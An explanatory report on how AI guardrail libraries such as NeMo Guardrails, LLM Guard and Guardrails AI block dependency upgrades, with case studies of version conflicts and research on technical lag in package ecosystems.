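# Safety tooling that blocks upgrades and the incentives to remove it

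## Why a safeguard can stop software from being upgraded

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or changing a file, and ordinary software carries them out. Teams that build agents often add safeguards, meaning software that checks, limits or records what the agent reads, writes or does. A filter screens the model's input or output. A tool-call check examines each request the model makes to run a function, such as a database query, and refuses any that break a rule. A sandbox confines the agent's code to an isolated part of the machine where it can do little damage, and a logger keeps a record for people to review later.

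Safeguards rarely run alone. An agent application usually sits on a framework (a library that handles the cycle of calling the model, running tools and returning the results), many smaller libraries, and a language runtime such as Python. The application and everything it runs on make up the safeguard's host. Hosts change quickly, and a safeguard may work only with an old version of some part of the host. A team that wants the new version must then wait for the safeguard to support it, work around the safeguard or remove it. How often teams face this choice, and how often they remove the safeguard, depends partly on how programmers assemble software.

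### Packages and version constraints

A package is a bundle of reusable code that its maintainers publish under a name and a version number. Python programmers get most of their packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), which holds over 700,000, according to *PCREQ* (Lei, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). The JavaScript equivalent, npm, had nearly 4.9 million in October 2024, according to *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (Mens and Decan, 2024).

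A dependency is a package that another package needs to run. A project declares its direct dependencies itself, and those packages bring in indirect dependencies of their own. The indirect ones accumulate. For example, *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) reports a cloud-software package on PyPI with 49 dependencies spread over 22 levels. An agent and its safeguard can easily share a library that nobody on the team has heard of.

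Each package states which versions of a dependency it accepts. This statement is a version constraint, and in Python it looks like this:

| Constraint | Versions it accepts | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `framework>=1.0` | 1.0 and anything later | lower bound |
| `framework<0.4` | anything before 0.4 | upper bound |
| `framework==0.3.2` | 0.3.2 only | pin |
| `framework~=0.3.1` | 0.3.1 and later releases in the 0.3 series | lower and upper bound together |

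The usual reason for an upper bound is semantic versioning, a convention for numbering releases as major.minor.patch. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* reserves patch releases for bug fixes and minor releases for new features, and allows only a new major release to break code that relies on the package. A maintainer who builds on version 3.1.0 can therefore accept any version from 3.1.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0. This doesn't apply to packages numbered below 1.0, where anything may change at any time. Someone building on version 0.3 of a young framework has no assurance that 0.4 will be compatible, so the cautious bound is `<0.4`.

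Tight version constraints can cause what SemVer calls version lock, where nobody can upgrade a package until every package that depends on it has put out a new release. Loose constraints assume compatibility with future versions that may not be compatible. Opinion among people who work on Python packaging leans towards loose constraints. Willison (2022), in the link-blog entry *5th September 2022*, cited an essay by Henry Schreiner on whether libraries should set upper bounds on dependency versions, and gave Schreiner's short answer as no.

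Safeguards have more reason than most packages to set an upper bound on the framework versions they accept, because their failures can go unnoticed. An incompatible plotting library produces a broken chart that somebody sees, but if a tool-call check is incompatible with a new framework version, the framework may stop calling it and the agent will carry on unsupervised. A maintainer who caps the framework version would rather have the installation refused than have the safeguard stop working without anyone knowing.

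### How a package manager chooses versions

A package manager reads all these constraints and looks for a set of versions that satisfies every one of them, a search called resolution. Python's most widely used package manager is pip. According to pip's *Dependency Resolution*, it starts with the newest version of the package the user asked for, reads that version's dependencies, takes the newest version of each, and continues in the same way. When two choices conflict, pip backtracks by discarding one and trying an older version.

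Sakib, Asaduzzaman and Bright (2026), in *SMTpip*, trace a real case in which a project pins the package `click` to version 6.6 and also requires `pip-tools` 4.0.0 or later. The newest `pip-tools`, 7.4.1, needs `click` 8.0 or later, so pip rejects it and tries earlier releases until it reaches 4.4.0, which has no such requirement. The installation succeeds, but the project ends up with a much older `pip-tools` than it would have had without the pin.

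This search is very slow in the worst case. pip's *More on Dependency Resolution* notes that resolution is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every instance. Most instances are easy, though. Astral's *Resolver internals*, which documents the rival package manager uv, says most resolutions need no backtracking.

A team can save a working set of versions in a lock file, which lists the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. Later installations reuse those versions. Astral's *Resolution* explains that uv keeps locked versions until someone requests an upgrade or an incompatible version. A safeguard's upper bound may therefore cause no trouble until months after the team installs it, when someone wants a new version of the framework.

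### A conflict with no solution

A hypothetical framework has five published versions: 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.1. The agent uses a feature introduced in 1.0. The safeguard's maintainers tested it on 0.3 and made that the highest version it allows.

- The agent requires `framework>=1.0`, which leaves {1.0, 1.1}.
- The safeguard requires `framework<0.4`, which leaves {0.2, 0.3}.

The installer tries 1.1 and finds that the safeguard rejects it. It tries 1.0, with the same result. It goes back through older releases of the safeguard, and if they all carry the cap, it has nothing left to try. pip then stops with the error `ResolutionImpossible` and prints the two constraints that clash. In the notation of Sakib and colleagues, a constraint *C* on a package picks out a subset *S(C)* of that package's available versions. For one shared package, a dependency conflict means that the subsets have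 no member in common:

*S(C₁)* ∩ *S(C₂)* ∩ … ∩ *S(Cₙ)* = ∅

With small changes to the example, the problem no longer produces an error. If the agent accepts any framework version from 0.2 up, the installer chooses 0.3 and finishes normally, leaving the host three releases behind with no message explaining why. If the safeguard's first release had no upper bound, the installer can pair that release with framework 1.1, a combination that satisfies every constraint but may not work. Astral reports this behaviour with upper bounds on the Python version itself, where resolvers go back to a release without the bound. It describes the results as "formally correct but practically incorrect", so uv ignores upper bounds on the Python version.

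Constraints can also hold a project on versions with known security holes. Mahon and colleagues analysed 378,573 PyPI packages and found that 4,655 (about 1.2 per cent) had at least one dependency for which they accepted only vulnerable versions. The check covered just 67 known vulnerabilities.

When a team hits the error, the pip documentation suggests first removing unnecessary requirements, then loosening the remaining ones, asking the maintainers of the clashing package to loosen theirs, or copying the package and editing its constraints. With uv, a developer can also override a constraint. Astral recommends this as a last resort when the developer knows the constraint is wrong, for example when a package rejects version 2 of the data-validation library pydantic but works with it.

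### One copy or several

A Python environment, the set of packages installed together for a project, can hold only one version of each package. If two packages require incompatible versions of a third package, however minor, the developer has to change or remove one of the two. A safeguard can therefore conflict with a framework because of a shared utility library, even when the two are otherwise compatible.

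npm avoids most such collisions by installing several copies. When JavaScript code running on Node.js asks for a package, Node.js looks in the nearest folder of installed packages and then moves up through the parent folders, so two parts of one program can each find a different version. An application can use version 2 of a library while one of its dependencies keeps a private copy of version 1, and neither affects the other.

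Installing separate copies of a package doesn't work for plug-ins, which have to use the same copy as the application. Denicola's *Peer Dependencies* gives the example of winston, a logging package, and its plug-in winston-mail. If the plug-in lists winston 0.5 as an ordinary dependency and the application uses winston 0.6.2, npm installs both, and the plug-in works with a different copy from the application's. For a safeguard, this would be worse than an error, because a tool-call check attached to its own copy of the framework would install cleanly but monitor a copy that the agent never runs.

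Denicola's remedy, which npm adopted, was the peer dependency. A plug-in declares which versions of its host package it works with, and npm must place one suitable copy where both the plug-in and the application will find it. This brings back the conflict that nesting had removed. *Understanding and Detecting Peer Dependency Resolving Loop in npm Ecosystem* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found peer dependencies in 61.15 per cent of npm's 2.5 million packages, and 5,662 packages with peer conflicts that could send npm into an endless loop, swapping two incompatible versions back and forth.

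npm versions 3 to 6 only warned about unmet peer dependencies. Version 7 refuses to install when it cannot resolve a conflict, according to GitHub's *npm 7 is now generally available!*, although it still works around most conflicts deep in the dependency tree. A developer can bypass the refusal with the option `--force`, or ignore peer dependencies altogether with `--legacy-peer-deps`. The advice to plug-in authors in npm's *package.json* is to accept as broad a range of host versions as possible.

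Debian, a Linux distribution, deals with the problem before users see it. Before each stable release, the release manager announces a freeze, after which every update needs approval. According to the Debian Handbook, the aim is to keep out new versions and allow only bug fixes. Users receive one tested set of versions. Version 13 has 69,830 packages, and Debian promised to support it for five years (Debian, 2025). When a package in the set has a security hole, Debian usually backports the fix, which means copying the smallest necessary change into the old version. A speaker at a talk that LWN covered said the reason is that the newest version might break a user's whole workflow.

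Software in a frozen release gets old. Debian 13 took two years and two months to develop, a long time to go without a new agent framework. The freeze also doesn't make incompatible software compatible. Debian drops packages whose maintainers don't fix serious bugs in time, and these could include a safeguard that has fallen behind its framework. Teams that install straight from npm can rely on backports much less. The research that Mens and Decan review found that npm maintainers infrequently backported changes to older major versions, even when many people still used them.

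### What counts as a blocking safeguard

A blocking safeguard has constraints or code that prevent the host from moving to a version its team wants. Whether a safeguard is blocking therefore depends partly on the team. The same package blocks a team that needs framework 1.0 but not one that is content with 0.3.

A package's version constraints don't always match what its code is compatible with. Lei and colleagues ran 2,095 upgrades on 34 deep-learning projects in Python, raising one library at a time and then running one of the project's scripts. In 140 cases pip could not reconcile the constraints but installed the new version anyway, and in 102 of those the script still ran. Of the 1,955 upgrades that installed without an error, 368 crashed. One crash came from an old release of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, which tried to import a function that a newer release of SciPy, a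 scientific computing library, had removed. The study covered ordinary packages rather than safeguards, a single script exercised only part of each project, and many of the upgrades were successive versions of the same library. Even so, by analogy, a safeguard's upper bound is weak evidence that it would fail on the new version, and a missing upper bound is weak evidence that it would work, so the only way to find out is to test it.

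Teams drop safeguards for other reasons too. A slow filter delays every request, and an inaccurate one refuses harmless actions or lets harmful ones through, but neither fault prevents an upgrade. An abandoned safeguard tends to start blocking upgrades as its host software changes, though an abandoned logger with few dependencies may still install without trouble for years. An active, well-funded project can also block its users for a few weeks after every framework release. One test is whether the team's complaint would end if a new release of the safeguard worked with the version the team wants but was no faster and no more accurate. If so, the safeguard was blocking the upgrade.

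### The argument in five premises

The case that blocking costs agents their safeguards runs as follows.

1. Software tied to fast-moving dependencies falls behind them.
2. New versions of those dependencies often break what is tied to them.
3. Teams sometimes cannot wait for the tied software to catch up.
4. Removal is then often the cheapest course for the team.
5. Removed safeguards often do not return.

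If all five hold, a safeguard that is more tightly tied to its host will have lower uptake (the share of projects that install and enable it) and lower retention (the share of those projects that still run it after a given time).

The first two premises could be true of half the packages on PyPI without any agent losing its safeguard. The argument depends more on the fourth premise, which is also where safeguards differ most from the ordinary packages that researchers have studied. Developers who want to upgrade an application can't just remove its database library, because the application would stop working, so they have to find another way. An agent keeps doing its job without its safeguard, and on most days its users wouldn't notice the change.

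## Three AI guardrail libraries that held back other software

Teams rarely announce that they have removed a safeguard, so removals are hard to count. The version conflicts that might lead to a removal are easier to trace because open-source maintainers deal with them in public. Three Python libraries for guarding language-model applications have each excluded a version of other software that their users wanted.

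| Library | Version it excluded | When that version came out | When the library accepted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeMo Guardrails | LangChain 1.x | October 2025 | 3 December 2025 |
| LLM Guard | Python 3.13 | 7 October 2024 | Never (last release May 2025) |
| Guardrails AI | LiteLLM 1.83 | 30 March 2026 | Not by 19 May 2026 |

The cases differ in why the library excluded the new version, and in whether anyone was still around to fix it.

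### NeMo Guardrails and LangChain 1.x

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Developers write conversation rules, which the toolkit uses to decide whether the model should answer, refuse or hand over to a tool. It relied on LangChain, a popular framework for building language-model applications. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.17 of the toolkit added support for LangGraph, a companion framework for agents, and could intercept an agent's tool calls. In autumn 2025, the toolkit accepted LangChain versions from 0.2.14 up to, but not including, 0.4.0.

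LangChain 1.0 came out in October 2025. On 24 October Pouyanpi (2025), a developer on the NeMo Guardrails project, opened pull request 1472 to support it. (A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which other developers review before it goes in.) Raising the upper bound from `<0.4.0` to `<2.0.0` meant editing one line for LangChain and one for each of two related packages. The rest of the job was much bigger. LangChain had moved many of its components to new locations, so Pouyanpi had to correct import statements, the lines that load code from another package, in 28 files. A typical correction looked like this:

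```python
# before
from langchain.chat_models.base import BaseChatModel
# after
from langchain_core.language_models import BaseChatModel
```

The old location no longer exists in LangChain 1.x, so code that still used it would have crashed. The cap therefore matched a real incompatibility, and loosening it without the other changes would have given users a broken safeguard. By contrast, most of the upgrades that violated a version constraint in the deep-learning projects Lei and colleagues tested still ran.

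The move also removed some features. Pouyanpi ended support for Chain objects, an older LangChain way of linking steps together, and told users to switch to its replacement, the Runnable interface. A built-in action for summarising documents was removed too. Teams that relied on either had to rewrite some of their code before they could upgrade the safeguard. Pouyanpi also dropped NVIDIA's LangChain connector from the optional dependencies until the connector supported LangChain 1.x, so NeMo Guardrails was itself held up by another package.

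The first draft of the migration had bugs. Greptile, an automated code reviewer, gave it a confidence score of 2 out of 5. It flagged a missing import that would crash one of the model connections and a fact-checking script that treated a message object as plain text. Teams that complain about a slow safeguard maintainer may underrate the work of finding and fixing such bugs, since a rushed migration can leave the host software running on the new framework with a broken safeguard.

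A second pull request, which Pouyanpi opened on 6 November, adapted the toolkit to LangChain 1.x's new format for model responses, in which tool calls and the model's reasoning arrive as labelled "content blocks". The revised toolkit looks for tool calls there first and then falls back to the old location. A safeguard that checked only the old location could miss a tool call and let the action through without raising an error. The risk of such silent failures makes an upper bound attractive to a safeguard's maintainer.

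NeMo Guardrails added support for LangChain 1.x in version 0.19.0, 40 days after the first pull request. The release announcement, copied in NewReleases' *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.19.0* (3 December 2025), describes this compatibility as "highly requested". The new version works with both LangChain 0.x and 1.x, so a team can upgrade the safeguard first and the framework later.

### The adapter that TruLens set aside

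Forty days was long enough for another project to give up waiting. TruLens is an open-source library for evaluating language-model applications, and it has a separate adapter package for each framework it works with. Its developers wanted to support LangChain 1.x while the NeMo Guardrails cap was still in force. TruLens' *LangChain 1.x Migration Notes* describe the resulting conflict:

- The LangGraph adapter required `langchain>=1.0.0`.
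- The NeMo adapter required NeMo Guardrails, which required `langchain>=0.2.14,<0.4.0`.

No version of LangChain satisfies both. The conflict also affected people who did not use NeMo Guardrails, because TruLens recorded its adapters' dependencies in a single lock file, and the package manager could not generate that file while both adapters were included.

The developers marked the NeMo adapter as deprecated and moved it to an optional group outside the default development install. Users could still install it, but only with LangChain below 1.0, so they could not use it alongside the new LangGraph adapter.

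What TruLens dropped was an integration. It didn't switch off a guardrail in a live agent, and no agent lost any protection because of it. The people who lost out were developers who wanted to evaluate an application with NeMo Guardrails and LangChain 1.x together, which NeMo Guardrails itself didn't yet allow. So the case is only an analogy for a team removing a safeguard, though I think—

on balance—a close one. The developers could wait for a component or go without it, and they went without the one whose absence broke nothing else.

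The notes also say that restoring the adapter once NeMo Guardrails supported LangChain 1.x would mean raising its version constraint, returning it to the default group, updating a build file and regenerating the lock file. NVIDIA added that support in December 2025, but in May 2026 the notes were still in the repository and still listed the adapter as excluded. This is weak evidence that nobody restored it, because developers often forget to delete notes about finished work. If the adapter did stay out even though restoring it took only a few small edits, that would fit the premise that removed components often don't return.

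Software other than safeguards was also slow to support LangChain 1.x. NVIDIA also makes the NeMo Agent Toolkit, which helps developers build and run agents. In the forum thread *NeMo Agent Toolkit for latest langchain & langgraph versions*, a user whose code ran on LangChain 1.0.7 reported numerous import errors because the toolkit installed LangChain 0.3.68. Someone replied that the upgrade was on the roadmap for January 2026, a month after NeMo Guardrails added support for LangChain 1.x.

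That user responded differently from the TruLens developers. The user changed the toolkit's version, edited its source code and got their workflows running, then hit new errors with another set of packages and asked for help. They also tried leaving out the toolkit's LangChain component, but then the toolkit couldn't load the plug-ins for the model connection and the agent. The user needed those plug-ins, so they kept looking for a combination that worked. A team whose agent runs well without its guardrail has less reason to go to that trouble.

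### LLM Guard and Python 3.13

LLM Guard scans the text going into and out of a model. In *LLM Guard*, a directory entry on the product, Cankurt counts 15 scanners for prompts and 20 for responses, which look for things like personal data, leaked passwords and attempts to hijack the model. LLM Guard might seem easy to keep compatible because it works on text alone and doesn't depend on any one agent framework or model provider.

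Many of LLM Guard's scanners are machine-learning models that need large, fast-changing libraries to run. In mid-2024, Protect AI, which makes LLM Guard, pinned the model library transformers to version 4.39.3 in its *pyproject.toml* file, allowed no PyTorch release after 2.3.0, and excluded Python 3.12. An application that needed a newer version of transformers for its own models could not share an environment with LLM Guard.

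Some of these strict version limits came from further down the dependency tree. According to Protect AI's *Changelog*, the maintainers locked transformers to an earlier version in September 2023 because another package, spacy-transformers, required that version.

Maintainers have to keep updating narrow version constraints. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / protectai/llm-guard issues and pull requests*, a listing from mid-2024, includes several updates proposed by Dependabot, a bot that suggests dependency updates. Over roughly two months, it proposed raising the upper bound on json-repair, a small utility, from 0.16 to 0.18, from 0.20 to 0.21 and from 0.21 to 0.24. One user also asked for Python 3.12 support, and another asked for a newer version of the tokenizers library to use a model from the company Cohere. The maintainers added Python 3.12 support in June 2024, about eight months after that version's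 release.

Python 3.13 came out on 7 October 2024. In *Support Python 3.13 (relax python_requires upper bound)*, LMartinezEXEX reported that pip would not install LLM Guard on it and asked the maintainers to drop the upper bound, or at least raise it to admit 3.13. LLM Guard's last release, 0.3.16, came out in May 2025 and still excluded Python 3.13. By then the delay was seven months, slightly shorter than the wait for 3.12 had been, but it became permanent because no further release came.

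Protect AI archived the LLM Guard repository in 2026, making it read-only. Ben (2026), in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, dates this to 9 July. Ben writes for Grepture, which sells a competing product, but other evidence is consistent with the date. Protect AI's list of repositories did not show LLM Guard as archived in March 2026, and by October Cankurt had reported both the archiving and Protect AI's statement that it no longer maintained the project.

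Ben links the decline to the purchase of Protect AI by Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, and says development slowed through 2025 and early 2026. The slowdown seems to have started earlier, since the changelog lists 23 releases between August 2023 and mid-June 2024, then one in August 2024 and one in May 2025. The purchase took place in 2025, so it may explain why work never resumed, but it can't explain a slowdown that began the year before.

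In an earlier acquisition, announced in January 2024, Protect AI bought Laiyer AI, the company that created LLM Guard, and said it would offer a commercial version with expanded features (Protect AI, 2024). The free version had five more releases by mid-June, so it didn't stall at once. Protect AI may have moved its developers to the commercial product after that, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

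The compatibility problems look much more like a consequence of the decline than its cause, since releases had already slowed before Python 3.13 existed. Once the maintainers had mostly stopped work, the version constraints they used to update every few weeks stayed the same while new versions of Python and the model libraries came out.

A fork (an independent copy that someone else develops) supports this reading. According to PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails*, the fork works with Python 3.10 to 3.14. It was available by June 2026, before the reported archiving date. If it works as described, anyone willing to do the work could have added support for Python 3.13. Newer Python versions are only one of several reasons the fork's developers give for their version. Others include faster releases, bug fixes and security updates, one of them for transformers.

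The download figures don't show users abandoning the original in large numbers. pepy.tech's *llm-guard* counted 269,747 downloads in 30 days in June 2026, more than a year after the last release and about 9 per cent of the package's all-time total. Nearly two-fifths of the downloads over the latest quarter were of versions older than 0.3.16. These figures include automated builds, which may download the package many times a day for a single project. They also don't show how many teams removed LLM Guard when they moved to Python 3.13, because new users could have replaced them in the total. Still, they are some evidence that a safeguard can block upgrades without quickly losing its users.

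### Guardrails AI and LiteLLM

For new projects, Cankurt recommends two maintained alternatives to LLM Guard. One is NeMo Guardrails and the other is Guardrails AI, a library that checks a model's output against rules the developer sets. Guardrails AI had a version conflict of its own. It depends on LiteLLM, which lets a program call models from many companies through one interface, and in May 2026 it declared this constraint:

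`litellm>=1.37.14,<1.82.6`

A security scan dated 19 May, *guardrails-ai/guardrails* (2026), checked the LiteLLM versions that Guardrails AI permitted against public vulnerability records and found seven advisories. Guardrails AI's upper limit on the LiteLLM version excluded the releases that fixed these vulnerabilities. A team that wanted a patched LiteLLM in the same Python environment would have had to override the limit or remove Guardrails AI.

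The seven advisories may not all expose every user to attack. The scan lists them by number without describing the flaws, and a flaw in a part of LiteLLM that a project never runs would matter much less to that project.

The cap may have begun as a security measure. On 24 March 2026 someone uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, to PyPI, followed soon after by another, 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. LiteLLM advised users to pin to a known safe version, such as 1.82.6 or earlier, or to a later release once LiteLLM had verified one.

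The Guardrails AI cap sits almost exactly at that boundary, which makes a connection likely. However, `<1.82.6` also excludes 1.82.6, which LiteLLM had audited and declared safe. A maintainer could easily have written `<` when they meant `<=`. The maintainers' reason for the cap is unknown, and the scan doesn't show whether the cap addressed a known incompatibility or had simply not been reviewed.

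LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. Whatever the reason for Guardrails AI's cap, it still excluded that version 50 days later, when the scan's author filed a public issue recommending a higher bound. The project was still active, and GitLab's advisory database records that it dealt with a malicious release of its own that same month. Whether the maintainers later lifted the LiteLLM cap is unclear.

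Waiting to lift such a cap can protect users. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version, 1.107.0, which a project that still had the old cap would not have installed. But the same cap can also keep users on a vulnerable old version, and which effect matters more changes from month to month. To avoid a permanent block, a maintainer could have excluded only the two bad versions, using `!=1.82.7,!=1.82.8`. That would have allowed 1.83.0 as soon as it appeared, but also 1.107.0 in October.

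### What three cases can show about frequency

These cases show that the problem exists and can affect maintained projects as well as abandoned ones. The block lasted 40 days from pull request to release at NeMo Guardrails and at least 50 days after a clean release at Guardrails AI, and it is indefinite at LLM Guard.

These three cases can't show how often guardrail libraries hold back other software, because each was included because a conflict occurred. A guardrail library that worked with LangChain 1.0 from the first day would have no migration pull request and no complaints. Conflicts involving popular libraries are also more likely to be reported publicly, since those libraries have more users to file issues. All three are Python libraries, which must share one copy of each dependency with their host. npm can install separate copies, which might make some of these conflicts rarer among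 JavaScript safeguards.

None of the three cases documents a team removing a guardrail from a running agent. TruLens set aside an adapter, and LLM Guard's downloads stayed high. To estimate how often blocked upgrades lead teams to remove guardrails, researchers would have to list the guardrail libraries available on a given date and record how many days each took to accept the next major releases of its dependencies. They would also have to track the projects that used those libraries, including those whose developers never complained, and count how many waited, found a workaround or removed the safeguard.

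## How far software falls behind its dependencies

The argument's first premise is that software tied to fast-moving dependencies falls behind them. For ordinary packages, researchers have measured this as technical lag, which is how far a deployed version is behind the ideal one. *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt* (Panter and Eisty, 2026) reviews 18 studies of technical lag and credits the term to Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues, who developed the idea on Debian packages in 2017. The term describes software that gets worse simply because time passes while its dependencies keep releasing fixes and features. The studies cover package registries, Linux distributions, Docker images, Android apps and GitHub's automation scripts. None is about AI safeguards, so their findings apply to safeguards only by analogy.

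### How to calculate technical lag

A lag figure depends on which version counts as ideal, how one measures the distance to it, and how one combines the distances when a project has many dependencies. Mens and Zerouali, in *Measuring Technical Lag in Software Deployments*, write each of these choices as a function. For one deployed component *c*:

*techlag(c)* = *delta(c, ideal(c))*

Here *ideal(c)* is the version that the project ought to be running, and *delta* is the distance from the current version to that one. For a deployment *D* with many components:

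*agglag(D)* = *agg*({*techlag(c)* | *c* ∈ *D*})

The function *agg* might be the maximum or the sum.

The ideal version need not be the newest. Mens and Zerouali asked 17 developers which version of a library is best to depend on, and let them give more than one answer. Fourteen chose the most stable version and nine chose the latest. If the ideal is the version with the fewest known bugs, a project can be "behind" because its version is too new, and it would have to downgrade to catch up.

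The choice of distance matters just as much. In late 2017, the JavaScript package youtube-player ran on old versions of two small libraries, debug and ms:

| Library | Version in use | Newest version | Time lag | Version lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| debug | 2.6.9 | 3.1.0 | 4 days | 1 major, 1 minor, 1 patch |
| ms | 2.0.0 | 2.1.1 | 198 days | 1 minor, 1 patch |

The youtube-player package had two outdated dependencies: ms, which was 198 days behind, and debug, which was 4 days behind. Debug was more outdated when measured in versions because it had missed a major release. Mens and Zerouali use the longest time lag among a package's dependencies as its overall lag, so youtube-player was 198 days behind. Adding the lags would give 202 days.

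Those time lags compare the release dates of two versions. On that measure debug would have stayed four days behind until its next release, however long youtube-player went on using the old one. Decan, Mens and Constantinou (2018), in *On the evolution of technical lag in the npm package dependency network*, use a clock that keeps running. They call a version "missed" if its number is higher than that of any version the constraint accepts. The lag of a dependency *d* at time *t* is then:

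*lag(d, t)* = *t* − (release date of the earliest missed version)

The lag is zero if there is no missed version, and a package's lag is the largest among its direct dependencies.

Suppose a safeguard requires `framework<0.4`, version 0.4 comes out on 1 March, and 1.0 follows on 1 June. On 1 September the lag is 184 days, counted from 1 March. If the framework's developers release a bug fix numbered 0.3.3 in August, the safeguard can use it, but the lag is still counted from 1 March because the constraint still excludes 0.4. This measure suits the study of blocked upgrades because it counts only the time during which a constraint excludes a newer version.

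### npm packages that exclude new versions

Decan and colleagues applied their measure to npm, using records up to 2 November 2017. They left out packages that had only one release, had not been updated since January 2017, or had no links to other packages. This left 120,084 of the 610,096 packages, with about 1.4 million releases and 8 million dependencies. They calculated the lag of each release on the day it came out and on the day the next one did.

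In the median month since 2012, 24 per cent of dependencies and 40 per cent of releases had some lag. Many of the other releases had no chance to fall behind, because only about a third of releases had a dependency that put out a new version before the next release. From 2016 onwards, constraints excluded a new version in about half of those cases. This last figure is more useful for safeguards, because agent frameworks change often enough that safeguards will regularly have the chance to fall behind.

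From 2015, lagging releases were on average seven to nine months behind. A quarter were less than 52 days behind, and a quarter were more than 284. Decan and colleagues had removed packages without recent updates, so these numbers describe software that was still maintained. They are also a lower bound on the lag users experience, because the calculation assumes that everyone installs the newest version the constraint allows.

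Maintainers were more likely to catch up with their dependencies in major releases. Some 49 per cent of major releases reduced the package's lag compared with the previous release, against 29 per cent of minor releases and 12 per cent of patches. If safeguard maintainers work in the same way, a team that needs support for a new framework may have to wait for the safeguard's next major release, even when the required change is small.

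Decan and colleagues also estimated that the share of releases with lag would fall by 17.7 per cent if every constraint followed semantic versioning and accepted all new minor and patch releases. The gain is modest because semantic-versioning ranges are designed to exclude major releases, which had become the most common source of new lag by mid-2015. Such a range would not have helped NeMo Guardrails, since LangChain 1.0 was a new major version, but it would have let Guardrails AI users install LiteLLM 1.83.0.

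The npm figures don't apply directly to Python. Python packages share one copy of each dependency, so the same constraint would hold back everything else that uses the library.

### Pins and ranges in other registries

Stringer, Tahir and colleagues, in *Technical Lag of Dependencies in Major Package Managers* (2020), compared 14 package managers with data from December 2018. They counted a dependency as lagging if a newer version was already available on the day the project published its own release. The shares for npm, PyPI and Cargo, the package manager for the programming language Rust, were:

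| Type of constraint | npm | PyPI | Cargo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pin | 51.6% | 51.5% | 36.3% |
| Upper bound only | 47.2% | 69.8% | 51.0% |
| Custom range | 38.6% | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Patch releases accepted | 34.6% | – | 13.6% |
| Minor and patch releases accepted | 26.5% | – | 2.8% |

Tighter constraints mostly go with more lag, as one would expect from premise 1. Part of this is true by definition, since a pinned dependency is out of date as soon as a new version appears. The PyPI percentages are also based on far less data than npm's, with about 29,000 project-dependency pairs compared to more than 8 million.

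How far a project falls behind depends on how often its maintainers revise a constraint, as well as how tight the constraint is. When Cargo projects with a pinned dependency put out a new release, the maintainers moved the pin to the newest version in 31.5 per cent of cases. On PyPI they did so in 0.9 per cent of cases and left an outdated pin unchanged in 54 per cent. A safeguard with a strict pin could therefore stay close to its framework if its maintainers moved the pin to the newest version each time they put out a release.

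NeMo Guardrails set both a lower and an upper bound on the LangChain version, and Guardrails AI did the same for LiteLLM, so both constraints are custom ranges. Fewer than a quarter of such ranges on PyPI lagged on release day. Presumably most maintainers set the upper bound just above the versions that exist at the time, and the lag builds up later if nobody raises the bound. Stringer and colleagues measured lag only when a new release came out, so they would miss the lag that built up after a project stopped releasing.

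Most outdated dependencies were one or two major or minor versions behind. In most package managers, the average delay was six to eighteen months. Stringer and colleagues estimated that using semantic-versioning ranges would remove a third of all lag across the 14 package managers. In Maven, the main package manager for Java, it would remove two-thirds, because nearly everyone there pins dependencies to exact versions.

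Rahman, Zahan and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Dependency Update Practice Of NPM, PyPI and Cargo Packages*, used data from 2004 to 2023. Their measure, time-out-of-date, adds up all the days on which a package's latest release would have installed something older than the newest version of a dependency. It then averages the totals over the package's *n* dependencies:

*TOOD(p)* = (1/*n*) × Σ (days on which *p* was out of date on dependency *j*)

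For example, the JavaScript web framework express was out of date on the qs library for one day between 30 April and 9 May 2013. Version 0.6.2 of qs came out on 2 May while express still pinned 0.6.1, and a new release of express updated the pin on 3 May.

The average was 109 days for PyPI packages, 166 for Cargo and 582 for npm. (Rahman and colleagues call the npm figure a mean in one place and a median in another, though in data this skewed the median would normally be well below the mean.) These are totals over a package's whole history, not typical waits for a single upgrade, and older packages have had more time to accumulate days.

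PyPI's low average fits Stringer and colleagues' finding that most PyPI packages set no upper bound on their dependencies. When those open-ended constraints are included, the share of lagging dependencies drops from 45.8 per cent to under 15 per cent. A Python safeguard that caps its framework version departs from the registry's usual practice, and its users will probably notice, because most of their other packages accept new versions.

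### Debian and Docker

Figures for Debian depend heavily on which version is treated as ideal. *On The Relation Between Outdated Docker Containers, Severity Vulnerabilities and Bugs* (Zerouali, Mens and colleagues, 2018) examined 7,380 Docker images that use Debian. A Docker image bundles an application with the system software it needs, and its contents stay fixed until someone builds a new image. In the median image, 82 per cent of the packages were up to date, and the outdated ones were typically one or two versions behind. Among images updated in 2018, the median was 98 per cent.

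Those results look much better than npm's, but Zerouali and colleagues compared each package only with the newest version in the same Debian release. In their worked example, an image contains version 1.1.1 of a package. Debian 8 also offers 1.1.2 and 1.1.4, while Debian 9 offers 2.0.0 and 2.1.1. They put the lag at two versions, but it would be four if they measured against the newest version in either release.

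Much of the software that counted as up to date was old. In the Debian 8 images, 63 per cent of the up-to-date package versions dated from before Debian 8 came out in April 2015. Another study led by Zerouali, which *MALTA* (2026) summarises, applied several lag measures at once and found some lag in every Debian-based image, including the lightest official ones.

*On Package Freshness in Linux Distributions* (Legay, Decan and Mens, 2020) compared 529 packages across five distributions as they stood at the end of October 2019. Only 28 per cent of the packages in CentOS were at least as new as those in Arch Linux, which ships new versions as they appear. The share was slightly higher for Debian's stable release. CentOS 8.0 was only five weeks old at the time and Debian 10 less than four months old, so much of their lag was there from the start, because their developers prefer versions that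 have had time to prove stable.

Many users of slower-moving distributions seem content with older software. Legay and colleagues surveyed 170 Linux users in early 2020 about several types of software. Debian Stable users rated staying up to date as moderately or very important in 54 per cent of their answers, compared with 80 per cent for Arch users. Debian supports each release for up to five years, so a host that sticks to its packages can be years behind even if nobody has neglected it.

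### Constraint, neglect and policy

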